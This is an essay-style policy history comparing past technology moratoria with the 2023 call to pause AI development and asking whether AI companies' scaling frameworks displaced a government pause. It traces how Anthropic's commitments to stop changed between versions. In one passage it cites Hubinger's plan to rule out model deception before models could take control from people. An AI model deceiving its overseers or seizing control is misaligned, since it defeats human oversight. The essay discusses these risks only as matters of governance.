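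No GM crop had caused a disaster, but Europeans had recently lived through the mad cow disease crisis. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe, then announced in 1996 that it had probably given some of them a fatal brain disease. Environmental groups campaigned openly against GM food, and British supermarkets removed it from their own-brand products. Howse and Horn observe in *European Communities* that people's ethical feelings about what they eat helped make the dispute extremely charged.

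In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would allow no new authorisations of GM products until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing them (edie's *EU*). Belgium and Austria later joined them, giving the group enough votes to block any approval by ministers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops itself when ministers were deadlocked, but for years it chose not to.

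American maize growers lost about $300 million a year in exports, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology*, a briefing for Congress (Hanrahan (2006)). Much of the cost therefore fell on people who had no vote in Europe. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in May 2003. The EU denied having a moratorium, but the organisation's panel found that one had existed from at least June 1999 (WTO (2006)).

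The trade complaint probably hastened the end of the halt, but the ministers had also got the labelling and tracing law they asked for. The Commission had proposed it in 2001, two years before the complaint, and it came into force in April 2004 (Agence Europe's *Commission authorises import and sales of Bt 11 genetically modified sweetcorn*). When governments still couldn't agree on Bt11, a modified sweetcorn, the Commission announced that it would end the halt (eFeedLink (2004)). It approved imports on 19 May, although most European consumers disliked GM food (DW's *Europe Lifts GM Food Ban Despite Public Opposition* (2004)). The campaigners kept much of what they wanted after the official halt ended. Even an industry spokesman conceded that the corn was unlikely to reach shops soon, and several governments kept blocking products that the EU had approved.

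### A pause on funding for risky virus research

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research alters a virus in ways that may make it more dangerous, usually to learn how a pandemic might begin. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily suspended such work in January 2012 and resumed it about a year later.

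The American government acted only after a series of laboratory accidents in the summer of 2014. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they made it hard to argue that good laboratories did not make mistakes. In July a group of scientists led by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch called for limits on experiments that might create pandemic viruses. Other scientists publicly defended the research.

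On 17 October 2014 the White House and the health department announced a pause on new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or easier to spread in mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later let ten of them continue. Privately funded laboratories could carry on, though officials asked all researchers doing such experiments to stop voluntarily. The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. No industry depended on the experiments, so the pause mainly hurt a small number of research groups.

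### How the AI campaign compares

The table sets the demand of the March 2023 letter beside the four halts.

| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | GM crops | Gain-of-function | AI pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | Biologists in the field | A mass movement and the Soviet Union | Campaigners, then environment ministers | Scientists worried about accidents | The Future of Life Institute and its signatories |
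| Who decided? | The biologists themselves | Three heads of government | EU governments and the Commission | The White House and health department | Nobody with power took it up |
| What stopped? | Two types of experiment | Test explosions | New approvals | New federal funding | Nothing |
| How long? | 7 months | Nearly 3 years | About 5½ years | About 3 years | At least 6 months, if adopted |
| Commercial stakes | Small at the time | Almost none | About $300 million a year for US maize growers | Almost none | Billions of dollars of investment |
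| Why did it end? | Scientists agreed on safety rules | The Soviet Union resumed testing | New labelling law and trade pressure | New review process | It never began |

Visible accidents came before the nuclear test moratorium and the gain-of-function pause. A mass movement drove the European halt and helped bring about the test moratorium. Recombinant DNA researchers stopped their own work before anyone was harmed. None of these conditions existed for the AI campaign in 2023. Nobody had traced a disaster to a frontier model, the first protests for a pause drew small groups, and the companies training the largest models carried on. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date.

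In the earlier cases, control over the work mattered at least as much as public alarm. The biologists paused their own experiments, the three nuclear powers stopped their own tests, European governments withheld an approval that the law already required, and American officials withheld government funding. None of them had to persuade a legislature to order private companies to stop. In 2023 the American government neither licensed nor funded frontier training runs. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could have paused their own work, as Berg had, but they had not signed the letter calling for a pause.

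Even Berg lost out by stopping first, because his laboratory's decision left an opening for Cohen and Boyer, who did the key cloning experiments with less worrying genes and became the legal inventors of the technology. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, described the same problem among AI companies in Analytics India Magazine's *No, the Infamous 6-Month AI Pause Letter Wasn't a Failure*. A company that paused would lose ground to less careful competitors, so he wanted someone outside the companies to be able to stop all of them at once. A university laboratory could survive losing such a race, but a company that had raised billions of dollars on the promise of a better model might not.

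The earlier halts also took years to arrange. The test moratorium came four years after the Bravo test. The Berg letter came about three years after Mertz's summer course, and the funding pause came about three years after the bird flu experiments. The 2023 signatories, by contrast, asked for an immediate halt.

### What did the signatories expect?

In the weeks after the letter appeared, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), they emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (about 26%), 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. Participants included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives,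 and all of them approved the way the paper represented their views.

Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their sample was small and far from random. MIT was overrepresented, people with more to say were probably more likely to reply, and nobody who had refused to sign was included. The results therefore can't show what share of all signatories held any particular view. This matters less for the main finding, because early signatories should have been more hopeful about a pause than most.

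None of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had strong confidence that a pause was realistic, and very few had signed the letter because they thought it might bring one about. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed expected a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. A large majority of those interviewed did not share its more apocalyptic fears and worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or concentrated power.

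They did all agree that AI development was moving too fast, and they had practical reasons for saying so publicly. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. The roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures alone would make no difference. Joe Kwon, a researcher, said he would be happy if the letter drew attention to the risks, even if the moratorium failed.

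### A failed proposal or a successful alarm?

Some signatories later judged the letter by that standard. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, told Analytics India Magazine that the signatories had "put the safety issue and the risk issue on the public agenda". He said the six-month pause had been something concrete to start the discussion, and was neither realistic nor sufficient. Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, thought it had become easier to discuss AI's harms in politics.

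Struckman and Kupiec collected similar statements in spring 2023, before the six months proposed for the pause had ended, so the low expectations were not just an excuse made after the campaign had failed.

The effect of the alarm is harder to establish. Politicians talked about AI's dangers much more in the months after the letter, at Senate hearings and at Britain's summit, but the release of GPT-4, the popularity of ChatGPT, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and the company heads' statement on extinction may also have contributed. The letter probably helped journalists and officials take the subject seriously. It had much less effect on voters' priorities, as Gallup's monthly surveys showed.

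A failed proposal can also make later ones easier to imagine. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, finds that researchers draw this lesson from the years after 1945, when governments considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. The best-known such scheme, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, failed, but the review cites the view that it widened the range of ideas people could consider for governing AI. This is a very loose kind of influence, and one could say the same of almost any failed plan. The evidence for the 2023 letter's influence is more definite, because the data-centre bill of 2026 quoted its call for a moratorium.

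The letter failed as a policy proposal, and treating it as an alarm made that failure more likely. Gary Marcus, the signatory who testified to senators in May 2023, would not defend a pause, so they had little reason to defend one either. In 1974, by contrast, Berg and his colleagues meant their proposal literally. They named two types of experiment and stopped doing them, so other scientists knew exactly what to copy. The 2023 organisers gathered far more signatures by asking people to endorse a general worry, but few of those people would have insisted on the pause itself.

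### Should campaigners have asked for something else?

In autumn 2023 the researcher Stephen Clare argued that a pause might be good policy but was bad politics. He pointed to people who oppose new housing near their homes. They ask for homes that are affordable, suit the neighbourhood and spare the local wildlife, and rarely campaign against building itself. If nobody can build on those terms, nothing gets built. England's most effective anti-building group is called the Campaign to Protect Rural England, and in the 1940s it helped shape a planning system that requires developers to get permission.

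Clare wanted something similar for AI. A company would have to convince officials that a new model was safe before releasing it. The requirements would include independent audits, ethics reviews, economic analyses, public reports on risk and perhaps compensation for people who lost their jobs. He thought this would win support more easily than a pause and was closer to what most people worried about AI wanted, which was safe progress rather than none.

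The polling supports him on popularity, since voters offered a choice clearly preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban. But that doesn't mean the milder demand would have passed. California's safety bill would have required much less than Clare's planning system, and the governor still vetoed it. If nobody knows how to prove that a powerful model is safe, a rule requiring proof amounts to a pause, and companies would quickly point that out.

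Others replied that housing was a poor comparison because builders are weaker than AI companies and governments don't fear falling behind China in housing. Campaigners against GM crops and nuclear power, by contrast, had opposed the technology openly and sometimes won. Climate protesters had also made extreme demands, such as net-zero emissions in Britain by 2025, and some people credited them with making a 2050 target look moderate.

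The European halt on GM crops partly supports both sides. Campaigners openly wanted to end GM food, but the ministers who blocked approvals asked in writing only for labelling and traceability, similar to the reasonable-sounding conditions Clare recommended. Open opposition created the pressure, and the modest demand gave officials a defensible way to act on it.

Nuclear power had a similar history. Protesters in Germany opposed reactors outright from the 1970s, and the Green party, which shared their cause, joined the government in 1998. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest reactors, then decided to close all its reactors. The last three shut in April 2023. The United States did not ban nuclear power, but strict rules and high costs helped keep its capacity almost flat after 1990. Clare's method can therefore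 work, and so can open opposition, though in Germany open opposition took about 40 years, a party in government and two serious accidents abroad, at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Elmore's case for public pressure

Holly Elmore, who went on to lead PauseAI's American branch, argued in 2023 for going straight to the public with a demand for an indefinite global pause. She thought people worried about AI had relied almost entirely on working inside companies and government, partly because the public had not taken the subject seriously before ChatGPT. She had previously worked on animal welfare, where radical groups break into factory farms and film them while moderate groups negotiate with the owners. The companies concede more to the moderates because dealing with the radicals would be worse. She thought a campaign for a pause could likewise help people asking for audits or licences win more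 concessions.

Elmore also defended the slogan itself, arguing that everyone could understand a pause, while "regulate AI" could mean almost anything and few people would understand a call to "align" it. A pause would put the burden on companies to prove their models safe, where she thought it belonged. In her view, the campaigners' job was to show what the public wanted, and they did not need to draft the policy because legislators would rewrite it anyway.

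Successful movements have often worked like this, including her examples, the campaigns for votes for women and against drunk driving. But these are selective, since far more movements have failed. The Berg moratorium and the gain-of-function pause also owed little to public campaigning. And leaving the details to others is risky, because whether a pause works depends on details such as what counts as more powerful than GPT-4 and when companies may start again.

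Elmore thought the main danger was party politics. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan and his opponents turning against it overnight. Instead, Bernie Sanders took up the cause three years later, and Trump opposed it. Most Republican voters still told pollsters they supported Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, so the partisan backlash she feared had not happened among voters by September 2026. However, no Republican in Congress had sponsored the bill.

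### Leicht's criticism

By spring 2026 a proposal for a pause had reached Congress, and Leicht argued that even people mainly worried about catastrophe should oppose it. He wrote that radicals help moderates only when the moderates want a milder version of the same thing, as they often do on climate, but moderate Democrats had rejected the whole idea behind the data-centre moratorium. He expected politicians to attack a pause as an easy way to show that they were not against technology, which would hurt cautious proposals.

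His other objection was that politicians facing an election would pass a domestic pause and put off the international treaty, which is the slowest and hardest part. Without a treaty, a pause in one country would push chips, money and researchers abroad. He thought this would be worse than no pause, because the industry might regroup in a country where voters had less influence over it. Leicht preferred to start with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, then build up independent auditing, and decide on stronger measures once the auditors had found out what was going wrong.

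Events later in the year partly contradicted his prediction about moderates. In September, the same month Sanders and Greg Casar published their bill, Governors Gavin Newsom and Wes Moore each proposed milder regulation. They may have been reacting to the radicals, or to the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown in the same weeks. These causes can't be separated, so the episode is weak evidence for either Elmore's or Leicht's view.

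The history of nuclear testing partly supports Leicht's worry about half-measures. In 1963 the three nuclear powers gave up on a complete ban and agreed to stop only the tests that spread fallout, in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. President John F. Kennedy won his generals' support by promising vigorous testing underground. Kimball and Boese find that the treaty reduced public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the part of the arms race that people could see, and underground tests continued for three decades. A law that dealt with electricity bills around data centres might reduce pressure for a pause in the same way. But the 1963 treaty was still well worth having for anyone who feared fallout, and it did not make the arms race worse than it would otherwise have been, although Leicht's argument would require that it had.

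### What the historical cases support

These four cases are all halts that happened, so they cannot show how often calls for a halt succeed. Other calls failed. Thousands of AI researchers signed the Future of Life Institute's own 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, but a decade later there was still no treaty. In 2019 a group of prominent scientists proposed a worldwide moratorium on creating gene-edited babies. Many countries already prohibited the practice, but governments did not adopt the global framework the scientists wanted.

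In these cases, governments and scientists halted research they valued, weapons they believed they needed and crops that foreign companies were eager to sell, so it is false that nobody ever halts a promising technology. A halt does not always become permanent, despite what opponents of a pause sometimes fear. Three of the four gave way to a set of rules, and the fourth collapsed.

These precedents offer much less support for the halt that the 2023 letter asked for, which would have made private companies give up their most valuable work immediately, without an accident, a mass movement or an existing power to stop them. The European example suggests creating the power to stop a technology before trying to use it. The EU had required approval for GM crops since 1990, so when the public turned against the technology, its governments needed no new law to stop new crops in 1998. An American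 licensing system for frontier AI, like the one Sam Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023, could have given a later government the same option.

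## Did scaling frameworks displace a pause that governments might have adopted?

Some people who wanted a pause blame the AI companies' scaling frameworks for the lack of one. They say the frameworks gave officials and experts worried about AI something easier to support. If so, the frameworks crowded out a pause by taking attention, time or support that it would otherwise have received. The charge is plausible because a framework includes a promise to stop under some conditions, so it can look like a milder form of pause.

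### How a scaling framework treats stopping

A company with a scaling framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping people with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that ability, the company must add stronger safeguards, and if those aren't ready, it must stop training or releasing such models until they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

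Anthropic had to apply this rule in May 2025, when it could no longer argue convincingly that its models would be of little use to someone making such a weapon. It turned on stronger protections, including tighter security against theft of the models and software that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. It kept selling its models and training more capable ones. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. Nine months after the protections began, Karnofsky (2026) reported in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial.

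An unconditional pause at the level of GPT-4 would have prevented Anthropic from training a more powerful model, whatever its tests suggested. Uncertainty about the risk would have been a reason to keep waiting, whereas under the framework it was a reason to add safeguards and continue.

Anthropic took on some of the burden of proof. From October 2024, its staff had to argue that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold, rather than rely only on a fixed list of tests. But if they failed to make that argument, the company had to add safeguards, and stop only if it couldn't provide them.

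### Three versions of the charge

The charge can mean several things, and each needs different evidence.

| Version | What it says happened | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | A government had a pause option and dropped it for scaling frameworks | A ministry paper, draft bill or minister's account that compares the two | Refusals that came before the frameworks or had other causes |
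| Middle | Advocates and officials worked on frameworks when they would otherwise have pressed for a pause | People who wanted a pause but spent their time or money on frameworks | Signs that they would not have campaigned for a pause anyway, or that officials would have ignored them |
| Weak | Frameworks made continued scaling the default, so governments did not take up a halt later | Officials who cite frameworks as a reason not to stop development | Officials who already assumed that scaling would continue, or who used frameworks to argue for a halt |

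Only the strong version requires that a government had a pause among its options. The other versions could be true even if no minister ever considered one, because they describe how scaling frameworks might have kept a pause from becoming an option.

### What the dates rule out

Most recorded refusals of a pause came before any company had published a scaling framework. Senators and Pentagon officials rejected a pause between April and July 2023, mainly because they expected rivals abroad to continue. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September. No known document shows a government considering a pause that year. The dates are therefore strong evidence against the idea that officials gave up a pause in favor of the companies' policies.

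Britain comes closest to a case in which scaling frameworks displaced a pause. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak declined to rush into regulation, and the science department recommended scaling frameworks to companies. Governments then endorsed the general approach at the Bletchley Park summit. But in April British ministers had already avoided the question of a pause, and Sunak said he was waiting because nobody understood the technology well enough to write laws for it, a reason he could have given without the frameworks.

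METR had consulted several parties about responsible scaling before September 2023, so an official could have heard of the idea that summer. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, clearly had, since the outline bill he put forward that September, SB 294, dealt with "responsible scaling". He followed it with SB 1047, which would have imposed binding duties on developers. This early evidence therefore suggests that the idea encouraged more regulation.

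Sam Altman had also told senators in May, before the frameworks existed, that he preferred conditions to a timed stop. But he wanted a federal agency to enforce those conditions through licensing. A senator he persuaded would have favored strict regulation, rather than a company's promise, over a pause, so if anything displaced a pause at that hearing, it was the licensing proposal.

The dates are much weaker evidence about where advocates put their effort or what officials came to regard as normal, because both could change over years. Karnofsky's account even supports the critics on this point. He thinks hopes for strict regulation were roughly at their peak when the frameworks appeared, a few months after Geoffrey Hinton and others had warned the public and shortly before the British summit. If officials were ever likely to consider a halt, it was around then, when some of the people best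 placed to argue for one were promoting frameworks.

### The critics' case in 2023

The sharpest attack came in October 2023 from *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Gabe, 2023). Connor Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author signed as Gabe. They wrote that they had discussed a moratorium with investors, politicians and many people who worked on AI safety. They said too many of the safety researchers privately thought progress towards human-level AI should stop, but publicly supported frameworks because a stop seemed unachievable.

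They said this made their own work harder. People often told them that they held a minority view, and that most AI safety experts thought there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They accused Dario Amodei of using Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look extreme, and criticised METR for calling its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. They argued that if enough experts had said openly that development should stop, the demand would no longer have seemed extreme.

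Leahy and Gabe's account is first-hand evidence that frameworks made a moratorium harder to argue for. It doesn't show that frameworks changed a government's decision, because Leahy and Gabe don't name any politician who would otherwise have supported a moratorium. They were also campaigning for one, and it is hard to know how many experts held the private view they described. One reader suggested that many people at the companies and funders hadn't called for a stop because they simply didn't want one.

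Another reader objected to the word "lying", pointing out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 if that is more likely to pass. This is a fair defence of the advocates' honesty, but it does not address the complaint about their influence, which is that legislators who hear only from people asking for $15 are unlikely to debate $20.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made a calmer objection that autumn. He thought that stopping should be the default, and that a pause should end only when developers had shown it was safe to continue. He worried that responsible scaling implied that any pause would be temporary, when researchers might never learn how to make the next generation of models safe. He also thought that if a company decided for itself when to stop, the competitive pressure driving it to scale would discourage it from pausing and then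 push it to resume quickly, so developers should have to convince an outside body.

Aguirre conceded that much of what the letter's organisers wanted from a pause was already happening, including work on standards and regulation. He complained that this work now had to keep up with a technology that nobody had paused. His position was stricter than the letter's text, which asked for a pause of at least six months and did not require developers to prove anything before they resumed.

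### The defenders' case

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, thought frameworks were a better way to get what the campaigners wanted. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of when it should end. He said they could ask companies to write that condition into their frameworks, so that development would stop until the companies met it.

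He hoped that governments would turn these promises into law. He presented this as one way things could go well, not as a forecast, and worried that any step could fail. In his plan, companies would first commit to stop at certain levels of ability unless they met safety targets. Governments would then make similar commitments compulsory for all developers. By the time models might be able to take control from people, companies would have to show that they understood a model well enough to rule out deception, or else stop scaling and work on understanding their models.

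Hubinger gave a political reason for starting this way. He argued that companies and governments are more willing to give up possible future gains than what they already have, so they would accept a strict rule about later models more readily than an immediate stop. Governments would also have an obvious problem to solve if most companies had adopted safety standards and a few were rushing ahead. He sympathised with people who wanted a complete stop, but did not think it was "(yet) realistic".

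In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would stop improving general AI and stop building the hardware for it, perhaps for decades. But he thought people's opinions about the risks varied too much to build a large coalition for that. People who considered the dangers distant, small or manageable could still agree to stop under certain conditions, and he hoped this agreement would make regulation easier.

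His opinion of a partial pause depended on the details. He thought an American law against training runs larger than the current ones would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first, if it had broad public support and the aim was to wait for a scientific way to limit the risks. But he did not expect Congress to pass one. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it.

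Karnofsky acknowledged the danger the critics described, that governments might treat frameworks as sufficient and either decline to regulate or simply copy them into law, but he judged this risk fairly low. He expected legislators to treat the companies' policies as a minimum if the public wanted stricter rules than the companies did. Otherwise, he thought a voluntary promise to pause would be better than nothing.

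Paul Christiano similarly thought that stopping at once would be safest in an ideal world, but that a global pause was unlikely without much clearer evidence of serious risk. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that he would have significant reservations about frameworks if he expected them to make regulation harder. He said he was not an expert on policy, but that in most discussions he had seen, the likely alternative to frameworks was less action.

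All three therefore doubted that governments would impose a pause soon. Their forecasts deserve some caution, because Hubinger worked for Anthropic and Karnofsky was married to its president. Influential people can also make a measure less likely to pass by saying that it cannot. But senators and ministers had by then spent six months refusing or avoiding a pause, which is better evidence for the forecasts than the defenders' authority.

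Christiano and Karnofsky published their views within days of Leahy and Gabe's essay, which had singled out Christiano for his silence. Both said they would prefer a pause in an ideal world, but on forums that few politicians read.

### Did frameworks take effort away from a pause?

The best evidence comes from a later argument among the same people. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, looked back at the choice advocates had faced three years earlier. Some, including him, had wanted to persuade politicians to slow AI directly, for instance by limiting the computing power used in training. Others had preferred conditional commitments, which needed tests for dangerous abilities and policies for responding to them. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding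 had moved to such plans.

The figure is one participant's impression. Another participant thought he had overstated it, because many researchers had continued to study how to make models safer. A member of METR's staff said that only two or three of its employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic listed 14 employees who had been part of the technical AI safety community in some way, but METR's representative replied that many of them had never worked in the field full-time.

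Even if Habryka was right about the 60%, much of it would not have gone to a campaign for a pause. A researcher who designs tests for dangerous abilities may have no interest in lobbying Congress. If METR had never existed, most of its staff would probably have found other research to do.

Karnofsky is a clearer example of someone whose effort went into frameworks rather than a pause. In October 2023 he wanted a global pause but had spent much of the previous few months helping to get frameworks adopted. He was a senior figure at Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of work on AI safety, and one reader urged him to use that influence to support a pause. He had already said that at least someone should campaign for one, though he had not decided whether it should be him. Without frameworks he might have campaigned for a pause, but he would still have had doubts about a partial one.

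The Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter, had the money to press governments for a moratorium. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth several hundred million dollars in 2021. Yet the institute left a moratorium out of its April 2023 recommendations to policymakers, five months before the first scaling framework, and chose to ask for other measures.

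Karnofsky replied to Habryka that weak political support for slowing AI had hurt the case for an immediate pause even more than the case for frameworks. He had seen almost no interest among policymakers in rules meant to slow development immediately. Habryka said he had never expected much support, and thought that by early 2026 there was about as much as he had predicted in 2023, or a little more.

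Frameworks therefore probably drew some talented people and some money away from arguing for a halt. No official is known to have switched from supporting a pause to supporting frameworks. It is also unproven that a larger campaign would have changed any government's position, because many of the officials' objections concerned China.

### Did governments turn frameworks into law?

The defenders had hoped that voluntary frameworks would help bring about regulation, and they got part of what they wanted. By 2026, 11 companies had followed Anthropic in adopting one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised the British and South Korean governments to publish such policies. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the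 limits they had set.

Williams and Freund consider the frameworks a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules for the most capable models. Anthropic (2026) also counted these laws as a success when it announced the third version of its policy. The company had an interest in saying so, but all three clearly resemble the frameworks, since they require developers to write down how they will assess and manage catastrophic risks.

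The American laws are much weaker than the ones Hubinger had hoped for. California's law, the milder successor to SB 1047, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they decide what it says and can change it if they publish their reasons. Karnofsky observed in 2026 that having such a framework had become a large part of the most promising regulation. He did not think governments had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under set conditions.

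Europe may be an exception. One reader of Karnofsky's post pointed to the AI Act's code of practice, which lets developers continue to develop or release a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to a conditional pause with some legal force. But each company makes the first judgement about its own risks, and signing the code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025 and could try to show in other ways that it was complying with the Act.

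In early 2025, a reader commented under Hubinger's essay that voluntary frameworks were not "pauses done right", although frameworks backed by international regulation might be. By 2026, Hubinger wrote that the original plan had always depended heavily on regulation, which was now "extremely unlikely to happen". He thought people should have less faith in it, and that Anthropic's new policy relied on transparency to reduce risk.

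### What became of the promise to pause?

Anthropic's promise had exceptions from the beginning, and the company widened them before it removed the general promise in 2026.

| Version | What it said about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic would pause training if safeguards fell behind, with an exception for an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | The promise remained, but Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones |
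| 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the general promise and recommended the stricter safeguards for the whole industry |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic would delay development in two limited situations and would strongly consider a pause in others |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes two situations in which the company would delay development. Both involve a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic had a clear lead with such a model, it would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost the lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model had contained the risk, it would delay until its own safeguards were at least as good. Stopping would disadvantage Anthropic least in these situations, since it would either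 be well ahead or competing only with careful rivals.

Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Aguirre had distrusted voluntary pauses for the same reason. Anthropic also thought that one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had reported that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible", and would probably need help from national security agencies.

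Karnofsky gave another reason, which applies to any conditional pause that a company runs itself. Announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because its policy would have required it to slow down or stop. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were good enough. He did not think the company had judged unreasonably, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

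He also said that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the frameworks, and that METR's original proposal allowed a company to continue if its rivals did. He accepted that Anthropic had let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were. Habryka recalled employees telling him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was a firm commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who followed the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

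Williams and Freund were less troubled, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They disliked the loss of the promise, which had at least made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. But on balance they thought it better for the company to admit its limits than to retain a commitment it wouldn't honour. They also noted that the company had kept its existing protections and promised regular public reports on risk.

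Other companies had similar reservations. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested in early 2026 that no company could slow down alone without government regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

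This history weakens Hubinger's claim that frameworks were a better kind of pause, at least while they remained voluntary. It is weaker evidence that the frameworks displaced a government pause. They would have done so only if officials declined to act because they trusted the companies to stop, and no minister or legislator is known to have given that reason. Richard Blumenthal had dismissed the companies' promises to the White House as unenforceable before the first framework appeared.

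### Did continued scaling become the default?

Even before the scaling frameworks appeared, most officials assumed that companies would keep building larger models. In the first weeks after the open letter, the White House and British ministers described policies for managing AI as it developed, and senators soon turned to licensing and testing. The frameworks fit this assumption and may have strengthened it.

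Scaling frameworks may have influenced what officials asked of companies more than whether governments adopted a pause. Karnofsky found that the policymakers he dealt with cared enormously about which precautions were possible without unduly slowing the industry, and that they could more easily require a practice if developers already followed it. When companies publish safety plans but rarely stop development for safety reasons, a legislator who thinks this way will require them to have a plan but not to stop.

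New York's RAISE Act is the best evidence that the framework model displaced a power to stop AI developers from acting. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law, which was built around published frameworks, and the agreed version had no such ban. But the original ban covered only the release of dangerous models, not their training. The industry had also lobbied hard against the original bill, so Hochul might have weakened it even without California's law as a convenient alternative.

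Other officials gave reasons that had little to do with frameworks. Gavin Newsom did not rely on them to justify vetoing SB 1047, nor did Donald Trump to justify refusing a slowdown in 2026. If the frameworks had persuaded governments that the companies had the danger under control, Trump could have said so, but he called the danger a hoax.

Supporters of a halt also used the frameworks against the companies. Bernie Sanders's office cited the companies' promises to stop when it argued for the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026. Anthropic had withdrawn its general promise seven months earlier, which gave the sponsors another reason to want a legal requirement.
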